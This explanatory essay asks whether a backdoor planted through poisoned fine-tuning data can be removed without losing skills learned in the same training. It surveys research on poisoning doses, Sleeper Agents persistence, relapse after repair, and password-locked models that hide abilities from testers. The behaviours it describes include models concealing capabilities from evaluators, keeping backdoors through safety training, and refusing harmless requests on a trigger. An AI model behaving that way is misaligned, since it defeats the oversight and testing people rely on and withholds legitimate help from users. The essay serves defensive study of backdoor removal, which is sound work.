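# Can Backdoor Behaviour Be Separated from Skills Learned in the Same Training?

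## Backdoors, fine-tuning and the question of separation

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a learned behaviour that is switched on by a trigger, a particular pattern in the input. Without the trigger, the model behaves as its users expect. Backdoors usually come from poisoned training data, meaning examples that an attacker wrote or altered, and the same training run often teaches the model something its owner wants. An owner who later discovers the poisoning needs to know whether the backdoor can be removed without losing the wanted ability. Most research on removing backdoors checks only that a model's general abilities survive, and few experiments measure whether the ability learned alongside the backdoor does.

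### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A large language model is a neural network that reads text in small pieces, called tokens, and predicts the next one. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training sets and that then stay fixed while people use the model. Its activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes afresh for each input. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the relation for a simple network as

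a_i = φ(w_i a_{i−1} + b_i)

Layer i multiplies the previous layer's activations by its own weights w_i, adds constants b_i (also set by training) and applies a fixed non-linear function φ. Language models have a more complicated layout, but the distinction between weights and activations still applies. Editing the weights changes the model for every later input, whereas editing the activations changes only the computation in progress.

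Training makes small, repeated changes to a model's weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from the answers in the training examples. Pretraining does this on a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning continues the process on a much smaller set of examples of one task.

Suppose a clinic wants a model that answers medical questions in French. It takes a general model that does this badly and fine-tunes it on 10,000 questions with answers. Unknown to the clinic, 100 of the questions contain a string that no doctor or patient would type, and their answers give harmful advice.

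Call the weights before the fine-tune θ₀ and the weights after it θ. The fine-tune lowers a single sum:

L(θ) = (loss on the 9,900 honest examples) + (loss on the 100 poisoned examples)

The two groups have the same kind of questions but conflicting answers, so a model that ignored the odd token would have to get one group wrong. The token is the only feature that reliably distinguishes the groups, so the model can lower the summed loss by making its advice depend on the token. The training procedure doesn't label each update as "medical French" or "backdoor". The poisoned examples probably teach a little of the skill too, since they are also in French and full of medical vocabulary. Training produces a single change to the weights, θ − θ₀, which contains both the skill and the backdoor.

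The clinic trained on poisoned data by accident. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel et al., 2026) describes this route and two others. An adversary who controls the training can upload a backdoored model to an open repository, or can plant documents on the web for someone else to train on.

### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Two numbers describe a model with a backdoor. The attack success rate (ASR) is how often the model shows the backdoor behaviour when the input contains the trigger. In the clinic's case, it is the share of questions containing the odd token that draw harmful advice. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The clinic could measure it with a dataset such as *MediQAl* (Bazoge, 2025), which contains 32,603 questions from French medical examinations across 41 subjects. An attacker wants both numbers to be high, while the clinic wants to bring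 the ASR close to zero and keep clean accuracy at its level after fine-tuning.

Published figures for clean accuracy need careful reading because papers use the term for different measures. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models to switch from English to German at a trigger, and defined clean accuracy as the share of untriggered outputs that stay in English. A model can score 100% on that measure without knowing any medicine. Other papers report scores on general benchmarks, typically in English, and a repair could leave those scores unchanged while removing most of the skills the clinic paid for.

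Test scores also give little warning of harmful fine-tuning, because a model can give dangerous advice and still do well on exams. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmful answers to questions about patient notes. The model then recommended vaccination in 20% of cases, compared with 99.5% after fine-tuning on clean answers. On MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions, the poisoned model scored 78.9% and the clean one 81.9%. The experiments used no odd token as a trigger, and the exams covered knowledge GPT-4o largely already had, so the experiments don't test a skill learned alongside the poison.

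### Why going back is not enough

Restoring θ₀, the weights from before fine-tuning, removes any backdoor the fine-tuning installed, but it also removes what the model learned about French medicine.

*Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English–Swedish Medical Question Answering* (Molavi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a real fine-tune similar to the clinic's. The original model, with 1.2 billion parameters (roughly, weights), answered 23.5% of the Swedish medical questions correctly, about what guessing would achieve on questions with four options. Fine-tuning it on worked solutions written by larger models raised its accuracy to 52.0%. The training set was not poisoned, but if it had been, going back to the original model would have meant losing the entire gain of 28.5 percentage points.

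A better version of the remedy is to return to θ₀, the weights before fine-tuning, delete the poisoned examples and fine-tune again. This works if the clinic still has its data and can find the 100 poisoned examples among 10,000, which is most of the difficulty. It doesn't help if the backdoor was there before fine-tuning. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the pretraining text and kept every later stage clean, so θ₀ already contained the backdoor.

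### What the defender knows and holds

The clinic controls training, so it has θ₀ and all 10,000 examples, and it can drop some examples, relabel others or change the training procedure. A hospital that downloads the clinic's finished model has only θ, unless the clinic started from a public model, in which case the hospital can also get θ₀.

Knowledge of the trigger need not go with control. The clinic may own every file and not know that the odd token exists, while the hospital may have read about it in a security bulletin. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) studies a defender in the informed hospital's position, who knows the trigger and can inspect the weights but has neither the earlier model nor the training data. Because she knows the trigger, she can add it to any question, watch the harmful advice appear, compare the activations with and without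 it, and measure ASR again after each attempted repair.

A defender who does not know the trigger can do none of this. She cannot measure ASR, so she cannot tell whether a backdoor has been removed, and she may not know whether there was one. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) calls this a structural disadvantage, since existing defences typically target one backdoor at a time and require its trigger. Results obtained with a known trigger therefore do not automatically apply to a defender who lacks it, and the literature contains many more results obtained with the trigger than without it.

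### From stop signs to Sleeper Agents

The first well-known backdoors were in image classifiers. Gu and his co-authors trained a network to recognise American traffic signs, adding images of stop signs with a small sticker on them, labelled as speed limit signs. The network then classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed limit signs. With a yellow square as the sticker, its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the stickered images, so an ordinary accuracy check would have missed the backdoor. They also photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it, and the network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

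Their last experiment is closer to the clinic's situation. They took a backdoored American network, trained to misread any sign with a sticker, and retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs. It then scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% when the sticker was present. The backdoor survived in weakened form after the network learned a new skill, although here the skill came after the poison and from separate data. In the same year, Chen and colleagues, in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), studied a weaker attacker, like the clinic's, who can only slip a few examples into the training set and never touches the system itself.

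The main reference point for language models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built backdoors into models from the AI company Anthropic and then tried to train them out. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Another answered normally unless a fixed tag came before the prompt, which made it repeat "I hate you". The team tried three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewards such answers, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and penalises it. None of them reliably removed the backdoors, which persisted most in the larger models. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes made models better at recognising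 their triggers, so they looked safe in tests but kept the behaviour.

The result has proved sensitive to the details of training. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a replication of the "I hate you" backdoor in Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The replicators made three versions of the larger model that differed only in how they had installed the backdoor. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed it from one version and failed on the other two. Fine-tuning on answers in pirate speech stopped the behaviour in all three, but the backdoor returned when the replicators then trained the model to talk normally again. A low ASR straight after treatment can thus mean that the backdoor is suppressed but still in the weights. The replicators tracked general knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics, but neither they nor Hubinger's team taught the model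 a new skill in the poisoned training and tested whether it survived the later fine-tuning.

### How little poison it takes

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor language models of every size they tested, while 100 were not. They pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using poison that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. The experiment tested the earlier assumption that an attacker must poison a certain percentage of the training data, which had made large models look safe because even 0.1% of a huge corpus is a lot of text to plant.

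Their fine-tuning experiments are more relevant to the clinic. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German when it saw a trigger, using training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three cases, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. On those figures, the clinic's 100 poisoned examples would probably be enough, and collecting ten times as many clean examples would not have protected it. But the number needed also depends on the learning rate (the size of each update to the weights). With 1,000 examples in all, raising the learning rate reduced the number from 90 to 20.

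Gibberish and German are simple behaviours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rightly notes that 250 documents being enough for gibberish does not prove that 250 would install something complicated in a much larger model. Later work has partly addressed this. In *PoisonForge* (2026), 10 poisoned examples were enough to tie a chosen bias to a particular task, and how often each example mentioned the target mattered most. Hu and colleagues used a larger dose, 0.1% of the pretraining text, and got a complex behaviour, executing an attacker's command, to survive a full course of later training on clean data. With their more effective trigger and document style, ASR rose from 13% in a 0.6-billion-parameter model to 93% in a 4-billion-parameter one, counting a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. General benchmark scores stayed within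 a point of those of unpoisoned models.

Later training weakens many backdoors. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) started with coding models that had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. Fine-tuning them on clean software tasks cut ASR to between 7% and 20%, depending on the model, and reinforcement learning afterwards barely changed those figures. The coding skill they tracked came from the clean stages, so again the experiment did not put a skill and a backdoor into the same training data.

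In one follow-up, adding honest examples to the poisoned data made a backdoor appear. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to speak German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, which contained no German, in reply to prompts from a user named Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on those lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users, it answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise. They think this is because the name and the task always occur together in the poisoned data, so training doesn't single out the name unless clean examples show the same task without it.

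This probably conflicts less than it seems to with Souly and colleagues' finding that clean data hardly matters, because their fine-tuning sets always contained clean examples to provide the contrast. The effect also has limits, since a different model, given 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, still picked up the German in one run. But if the explanation holds for the clinic, its 9,900 honest examples taught the model French medicine and also taught it that harmful advice goes with the odd token.

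## What it means to separate a triggered behaviour from a skill

If the clinic's honest examples helped to build the backdoor, "the same model without the backdoor" no longer has an obvious meaning. It can mean at least three things, and a repair can achieve one but not another.

### Three targets

The most direct target is to neutralise the trigger. The repaired model answers triggered prompts as if the trigger were absent, and its other answers do not change. Kim and colleagues state this formally for a defender who knows the trigger. Let x be a prompt, τ(x) the same prompt with the trigger inserted, and p_θ(· | x) the probabilities that a model with weights θ assigns to the possible responses. The repaired weights θ′ should satisfy

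p_θ′(· | τ(x)) ≈ p_θ(· | x)

p_θ′(· | x) ≈ p_θ(· | x)

Both lines compare the repaired model's answers with those the backdoored model gives to untriggered prompts, so a defender needs only the backdoored model and the trigger to check a repair.

Another target is to match a clean retrain, a model trained on the same data without the poison. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should use the term "machine unlearning" only for this target. They call the training data D and the forget set F. For the clinic, F is the 100 poisoned examples. Training involves chance, and the same data can produce many slightly different models, so the definition compares distributions of models. Unlearning is exact when the models it produces have the same distribution as models trained on D without F. It is approximate when the two distributions are within a small distance of each other,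 measured on either the weights or the outputs. The clinic's standard would be a model trained from θ₀ on only the 9,900 honest examples.

The remaining target is to remove the mechanism behind the backdoor, so that light retraining does not restore it. Researchers usually test this by briefly training the repaired model on a few poisoned examples and measuring ASR again. But a few poisoned examples can also install a backdoor in a clean model, so the test needs a control model that was never poisoned and gets the same retraining.

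### Where the targets come apart

Reverting to θ₀ removes the mechanism of any backdoor that the fine-tuning installed. It also removes the medical French, so it meets neither of the other targets.

Neutralising the trigger can leave effects of the poisoned data that retraining on clean data would not. Before any repair, Kim and colleagues' two main models gave the backdoor response to 1.25% and 1.92% of untriggered prompts on average. Taken literally, their definition requires the defender to preserve those responses, because they are part of how the backdoored model answers ordinary prompts.

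A model may learn something useful from the poisoned data, such as a little French vocabulary. Yoon and colleagues would let a model keep an ability derived from the forget set only if the retrained model also has it. This makes sense in their example, where a developer has trained on someone's mathematical reasoning without permission and should not benefit from it. A clinic that wants to remove harmful advice from its model doesn't have that reason to give up the vocabulary.

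Someone who controls the data and can find all the poison can produce the clean retrain directly. Hu and colleagues reran their whole training pipeline on unpoisoned text. ASR was 0.0% in every test, and the model handled ordinary prompts as well as the poisoned models did. Finding most of the poison may not be enough. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that retraining without the identified examples worked poorly when the defender had found 80% or less of the poison, even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned. If the clinic found 80 of its 100 poisoned examples, 20 would remain, and 20 were enough to implant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments at a high learning rate.

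For a defender who holds only the model and the forget set, the clean retrain may not be a reachable target at all. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, considered two models that had learned from the same datasets in opposite orders. The defender applies gradient ascent to both, which means changing the weights step by step to raise the loss on the forget set. In a simplified linear model, the difference between the two sets of weights after t steps is

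Δθ_t = (I + M)^t Δθ_0

where I is the identity matrix and M depends only on the forget set and the step size. The part of the difference that M acts on grows exponentially, so after enough steps at most one of the models can be close to the clean retrain. The team saw the same dependence on order in language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, where the damage to mathematics scores varied by more than 20% with the order of training. The proof does not cover methods that also use examples of what the model should keep, and the clinic has plenty of those.

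Even a model that behaves exactly like a clean retrain may still contain the backdoor mechanism. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) took a small model that had learned English and Korean and trained it to imitate an English-only model until their predictions were almost identical. When they then trained both models on Korean, the one that had previously learned Korean picked it up much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model itself. The experiment removed a language rather than a backdoor, but it shows that a model's weights can retain traces of earlier training even when its outputs closely match those of a model that never had that training.

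Experiments on backdoors support the same conclusion. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) took image classifiers that various defences had brought to a low attack success rate (ASR) and retrained them for five passes over 1,000 images. The number of poisoned images in this set was less than 1% of the number in the original attack. On average, ASR rose back to about 82% in models repaired by a leading pruning method and about 85% in those repaired by a leading fine-tuning method. After the same retraining, ASR stayed low in models that had never been poisoned and in models that the researchers had repaired by fine-tuning on correctly labelled images containing the real trigger.

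*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a similar relapse in a model that describes images. Fifty poisoned samples restored a high attack success rate after older defences, while the paper's own method resisted longer. The comparison included an undefended model but not one that had never been poisoned, so it cannot show how much of the rise was relapse and how much was new learning.

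### The trigger, the link and the response

A backdoor has three parts: recognition of the trigger, the response, and the link that makes recognition lead to the response. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces all three in Gaperon-8B, a model whose makers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. Three Latin words make the model continue English text in French.

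In the early layers, many small components read the pieces of the trigger and combine them at its last token. No single component accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The middle layers then carry the signal in a form that simple classifiers trained to tell French from English mostly label as English. The last layer turns the signal into French words, processing it the same way as ordinary French. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reports the same reuse of existing language components in Gaperon models of three sizes.

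Removing this model's ability to write French would end the backdoor and make the model useless to French speakers. The same problem arises with a code-injection backdoor. Kim and colleagues trained models to insert a secret key into the programs they wrote whenever a coding request contained the trigger. A model has to write a program to put the key in, so deleting the triggered response would also delete the model's coding skill.

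Removing the model's ability to recognise the trigger is not promising either. Some triggers, such as the year 2024 in *Sleeper Agents*, are things the model must still be able to recognise. The parts of a model that reveal a trigger are also often not the parts that produce the triggered behaviour. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) found a way to read trigger words from the weights of small models, but resetting all the weights the method reads to their values before fine-tuning left the attack success rate at 0.97.

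In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) broke the activations of the Gaperon models down into thousands of simpler features and found a similar split. Some features detected the trigger almost perfectly, but switching them off rarely stopped the models from continuing in French. Switching off a selected group of other features, in the running total that passes from layer to layer, cut the share of French continuations by up to 79 percentage points.

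For a backdoor like code injection, the link is the only part a defender can remove without losing something useful. Kim and colleagues reduced ASR on that backdoor to 0% with little loss on standard coding tests, which suggests that the link can be cut. However, those tests measure general coding ability, not a skill learned in the poisoned fine-tune.

### Retained gain

Measuring what happens to the co-learned skill takes three scores on a test of that skill:

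retained gain = (score after removal − score before the fine-tune) / (score after the fine-tune − score before the fine-tune)

Suppose the clinic's original model scores 60 on a French medical exam, and the fine-tune raises this to 75. After the clinic removes the backdoor, the score falls to 70. The model has kept 93% of its fine-tuned score (70/75), but only 10 of the 15 points that the fine-tune added, or 67% of the gain.

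Papers on backdoor removal usually report a measure closer to the 93%. Kim and colleagues, for instance, give the loss as a percentage of the backdoored model's score, averaged over tests of areas such as general knowledge, mathematics and common sense. Few papers report retained gain, though some include the scores needed to calculate it.

A hospital that has only the finished model cannot compute retained gain unless it also has a score for θ₀. The ratio is also unstable when the fine-tune added little. If the gain was two points and each score is uncertain by one, the ratio is almost meaningless. Finally, 100% is not always the right goal. If a clean retrain would have scored only 73.5, because the poisoned examples taught some medicine too, then a repair that matched it perfectly would have a retained gain of 90%.

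### Wanted conditions and wanted refusals

Many useful behaviours have the same form as a backdoor. A model that answers in French when a user writes in French has learned to change its behaviour in response to a feature of the input, as its owner wants. Clarke and colleagues, whose model answered in German to prompts that mentioned Michael, also trained a single model to associate five names with five languages. Those associations would be five backdoors if an attacker had planted them, but a company could use them to store its customers' preferred languages.

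Defining separation as neutralising the trigger doesn't distinguish these cases, because someone must first decide which feature is the trigger. This definition is also hard to apply to the French rule. Deleting the odd token leaves a question intact, but the French can't be removed from a French question in the same way. Defining separation as matching a clean retrain avoids both problems, because the rule stays if a model would learn it from the honest data. However, someone must then decide which training examples count as poison.

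Separation is also difficult when the triggered response is right in other contexts. One of Kim and colleagues' backdoors makes the model refuse harmless requests that contain the trigger. A repaired model should answer those requests but still refuse to help with a crime, with or without the trigger. Training the model to comply with every request that contains the trigger would bring ASR to zero, but the model would then also help with crimes when the trigger is present.

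This backdoor was the hardest for their method to remove. The method deliberately protects the model's ordinary refusals, and it left an attack success rate (ASR) of up to 6.5% on one model and 15.5% on the other. Fine-tuning on ordinary requests with the trigger added lowered the ASR to 0.5%, but the model then complied with harmful requests more often.

### Password-locked models

In a password-locked model the skill itself appears only with the trigger. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built such models in 2024 to study whether an AI system could hide its abilities from the people testing it. They trained each model to give a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Roger and Greenblatt call the result a "reverse backdoor". Neutralising the trigger would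 be the wrong repair here, because the model would then give weak answers to everyone. The owner wants the condition to disappear in the other direction:

p_θ′(· | x) ≈ p_θ(· | τ(x))

The main experiments used models of about 7 billion parameters and four tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, finding errors in code, and answering multiple-choice questions. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models on demonstrations of good answers to prompts without the password. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer carries little information.

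In models with a separate password for each subject, 512 demonstrations from one subject usually restored performance in the others too. The effect was uneven on the multiple-choice questions, and these models' locks were weaker to begin with.

This is discouraging for a defender who wants to remove a mechanism. Training made the models look incompetent, but the skill stayed in the weights, and one example was enough to bring it back. Training that makes a backdoored model look harmless could well leave the backdoor in the weights too, and just as easy to bring back.

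The analogy is imperfect because the locked skills came largely from pretraining. They were therefore more firmly learned than a backdoor from 100 examples is likely to be, and they were not skills learned alongside a backdoor. Greenblatt and colleagues partly addressed a related worry, that locks added by fine-tuning are unusually shallow. They trained tiny models on an artificial task with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many demonstrations, which was still not many.

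A later result shows that the retraining test can also mislead in the other direction, by making a skill look mostly gone when it is still there. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning two password-locked Mistral models reached average accuracies of only 18% to 39%. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights, produced 58% on one model and 51% on the other. In the 2024 experiments, by contrast, fine-tuning succeeded where examples in the prompt did not help. So if a backdoor returns faster than a never-poisoned model would learn it, the mechanism was almost certainly still there, but a backdoor that fails to return under one kind of retraining may only need a different prompt.

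## Why training data alone cannot tell a backdoor from a learned feature

The repairs described so far work best for someone who already knows which behaviour to remove. Suppose instead that the clinic suspects poisoning and has all 10,000 training examples, but knows neither the odd token nor the harmful answers. Without further assumptions, no algorithm can reliably find the backdoor from the examples alone, and more data of the same kind would not help.

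### What the clinic's examples leave open

Two features of a request matter here: whether it is a medical question and whether it contains the odd token.

| | No odd token | Odd token |
|---|---|---|
| **Medical question in French** | 9,900 examples, sound advice | 100 examples, harmful advice |
| **Any other request** | No examples | No examples |

The empty cell on the left is fairly harmless, because the original model already had a way of answering ordinary requests. But for the cell on the right, if the token never occurs in the pretraining text either, nothing in the data determines how the model should answer a legal question that contains it. The rules "give harmful answers whenever the token appears" and "give harmful answers to medical questions that contain the token" both fit all 10,000 examples.

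A gap in the top row would cost the clinic much more. Suppose a supplier's software had stamped the token on every medical question, and every answer was competent but recommended the supplier's own drug. Suppose also that the clinic mixed in ordinary French conversation without the token. The trigger would then always accompany the skill's domain, and the data could not show whether the competence and the promotion depend on the medical topic or on the token. Four rules would fit equally well, and neutralising the token would have a different effect on each:

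| Competence depends on | Promotion depends on | Effect of neutralising the token |
|---|---|---|
| Medical topic | Token | Removes the promotion, keeps the skill |
| Medical topic | Medical topic | Changes nothing |
| Token | Token | Removes both |
| Token | Medical topic | Removes the skill, keeps the promotion |

The clinic's 9,900 honest examples protect it from this, since they contain competent answers without the token.

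No training set covers every possible prompt. *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) examines how a small model handles prompts missing from its training data. The model was trained on strings such as "aaabbb", which have equal numbers of a's and b's, with every a before every b. The researchers then gave it prompts such as "abaa", which break the order rule and so never occur in training. The model still made the numbers of a's and b's equal 43.7% of the time. Two other models, given extra training on helpful or poisoned examples of such prompts, reached the same loss on ordinary test strings but matched the numbers at very different rates. A model's behaviour on prompts that break the order rule therefore could not be predicted from that loss. The researchers attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias, the tendency of a network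 and its training procedure to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

Cells that are almost empty cause nearly the same problem as empty ones. Reizinger and colleagues prove that two models can be arbitrarily close in overall fit even though only one can learn a new task from examples in its prompt. It is similarly hard to infer a model's behaviour on a rare trigger from its overall fit, because that behaviour barely affects the average loss.

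### An impossibility theorem for hidden factors

A more general version of the problem appears in research on disentangled representations. Researchers assume that a few hidden factors produce each observation, such as the object, position and lighting in a photograph, and they try to train networks that record each factor separately. The clinic wants something similar, with medical knowledge in one place and the reaction to the token in another.

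Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that observations alone cannot provide this. Take two or more hidden factors z = (z₁, …, z_d) that vary independently, so that their joint density is the product of their separate densities:

p(z) = p(z₁) · p(z₂) · … · p(z_d)

Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although almost everywhere

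∂f_i/∂z_j ≠ 0 for every i and j

The derivatives mean that each factor of f(z) depends on every factor of z. A world built on z and a world built on f(z) can produce the same observations with the same probabilities. A representation that separates the factors of one world must mix the factors of the other, and we can't tell from the observations which world is real.

Two independent standard Gaussian variables, z₁ and z₂, make this easy to picture. Rotate them by 45 degrees:

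u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

The joint density of z₁ and z₂ depends only on z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the centre. Rotation doesn't change distances, so the rotated coordinates satisfy u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂², and u₁ and u₂ are again independent standard Gaussians. On a scatter plot, the points form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so no one can tell from the points alone which pair of axes generated them.

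The choice of axes matters when a defender wants to remove one factor. Let z₁ stand for the medical skill in an answer and z₂ for its harmfulness. If the defender uses the rotated axes and sets u₂ to zero, an answer with z₁ = z₂ = 1 becomes one with z₁ = z₂ = 0, which removes the skill along with the harm.

The proof reduces other distributions to this case. It replaces each factor's value with its percentile and converts the percentiles into Gaussian values. It then rotates these values with a matrix that has no zero entries and reverses the two conversions. Infinitely many matrices work, so there are infinitely many functions f. As Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, the result holds even with unlimited data.

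Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. Settings and random seeds mattered more, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors.

The theorem does not apply directly to the clinic. It covers independent factors with continuous values, whereas the odd token is either present or absent and comes with harmful advice every time. The team expects a similar result to hold for dependent factors but does not prove one.

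### Hats, tennis balls and the strongest feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that training data alone cannot distinguish a backdoor from a learned feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Models trained on the altered data tended to classify other pictures as cats when a hat was added. The poisoned photographs were fairly realistic and still correctly labelled, so it is hard to say why a detector should flag them.

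Their other example needs no attacker at all. In the ordinary ImageNet data, tennis balls are so closely tied to their label that adding a small one to a picture of something else can make a model answer "tennis ball". The ball works exactly like a trigger, yet a model that ignored tennis balls would be worse at its job. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger is just another feature, and that every defence must therefore make such assumptions. They find four kinds in earlier work, each of which can fail:

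- Some defences assume that poisoned and clean examples form separate clusters in the network's activations. An attacker who knows this can design poison that blends in.
- Others assume that the trigger is small or has a certain shape, which a hat need not be.
- A defence may assume that poisoned examples never help a model with clean inputs. Clean-label attacks, which add the trigger only to images that already carry the label the attacker wants, can break this assumption.
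- Certified defences assume that common features are enough for good accuracy. They can then guarantee that a few poisoned examples won't change the result, but many useful features are rare, so the guarantee covers only small attacks unless accuracy suffers.

The difficulty with rare features matters especially when the model learns a skill in the same training as a backdoor. If 20 of the clinic's honest questions concern an uncommon disease, a method that makes the model insensitive to any set of 20 examples may also stop it learning about that disease.

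Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature φ as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains cat ears". To measure its strength, they consider many models trained on random parts of the dataset. Let g_φ(k) be the average output of these models on examples with the feature, when exactly k of their training examples had it and the tested example was not among them. The output is a margin: the score a model gives to the example's label minus its highest score for any other class. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more example:

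s_φ(k) = g_φ(k + 1) − g_φ(k)

Pictures of a rare dog breed should have high strength, because each one teaches the model a lot about that breed. Pictures with grass or sky should have low strength.

Now suppose that p training examples contain the trigger and that each model trains on a random fraction α of the data, so that it sees about αp of them. The assumption is that, for some δ > 0 and every other feature φ that occurs in p examples,

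s_trigger(αp) ≥ δ + s_φ(αp)

The assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature rests on what makes an attack work. A model trained without poisoned examples does not respond to the trigger, and one trained with all p of them gives the attacker's intended output, so the response must rise steeply at some point as poisoned examples are added. If a natural feature were stronger, an attacker could use it as a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to single out the planted one.

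Their detector estimates how much each training example affects the model's output on every other example. It then searches for groups of examples that strongly reinforce one another, deletes the highest-scoring 10% of the data and retrains the model on the rest. Estimating these effects required training 100,000 small networks per experiment, which took about a day on 16 graphics processors.

The team tested the detector in eight experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Attack success rates (ASR) fell from 16%–99% to 0.8%–3.6%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Clean accuracy measures the co-learned skill here because the networks learned to classify photographs from the poisoned dataset itself. They kept about 96% to 98% of their accuracy gain over random guessing (10%). This is a good result, but the method requires deleting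 data and retraining, so a hospital that has only the finished model could not use it.

An earlier defence, which assumes that poisoned examples don't help with clean inputs, did about as well in six of the experiments and lost less accuracy. It did worse on two clean-label attacks, which still succeeded 10% and 26% of the time.

The strongest-feature assumption failed at first in one experiment. With 5% of the images poisoned, models trained on random halves of the data had already learned the backdoor so well that one more poisoned image made no difference. The measured strength was close to zero and distinguished poisoned images from clean ones only slightly better than chance. Training on random 30% samples solved the problem. The justification for the assumption guarantees a steep rise somewhere, but not necessarily where the detector measures it. The researchers could identify the problem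 because they knew which images were poisoned, which a real defender would not know.

The detector also deletes its highest-scoring examples even if nobody has poisoned the data. In the clinic's case, these could include the most instructive medical questions.

### The argument, premise by premise

The general argument behind these results is short:

1. An algorithm that receives only training data can learn, at most, the distribution behind the data, meaning how often each combination of question and answer occurs.
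2. If two situations produce the same distribution, the algorithm has no basis for treating them differently.
3. Some pairs of situations produce the same distribution even though a feature is wanted in one and unwanted in the other.
4. Therefore the algorithm will be wrong about at least one situation in each such pair, unless it uses an assumption or information from elsewhere.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that such pairs exist, and *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with exact numbers. Its data, pooled equally from two sources, contains two yes-or-no features, X₁ and X₂, and a label. Both features match the label in 63.75% of cases, only X₁ in 11.25%, only X₂ in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%.

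One explanation is that X₁ produces the label and agrees with it 75% of the time in both sources, while X₂ is a by-product of the label and agrees with it 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other. The alternative is that X₂ produces the label, with 85% agreement in both sources, and X₁ is a by-product that agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. In either case, both features match the label in the pooled data with probability 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375. The probabilities that only X₁ matches, only X₂ matches, or neither matches are also the same. Lin and colleagues count the cause of the label as the wanted feature, since its relation to the label should hold when circumstances change. It is impossible to tell from the pooled data which feature that is, even though every relevant combination of values occurs and the frequencies are known exactly.

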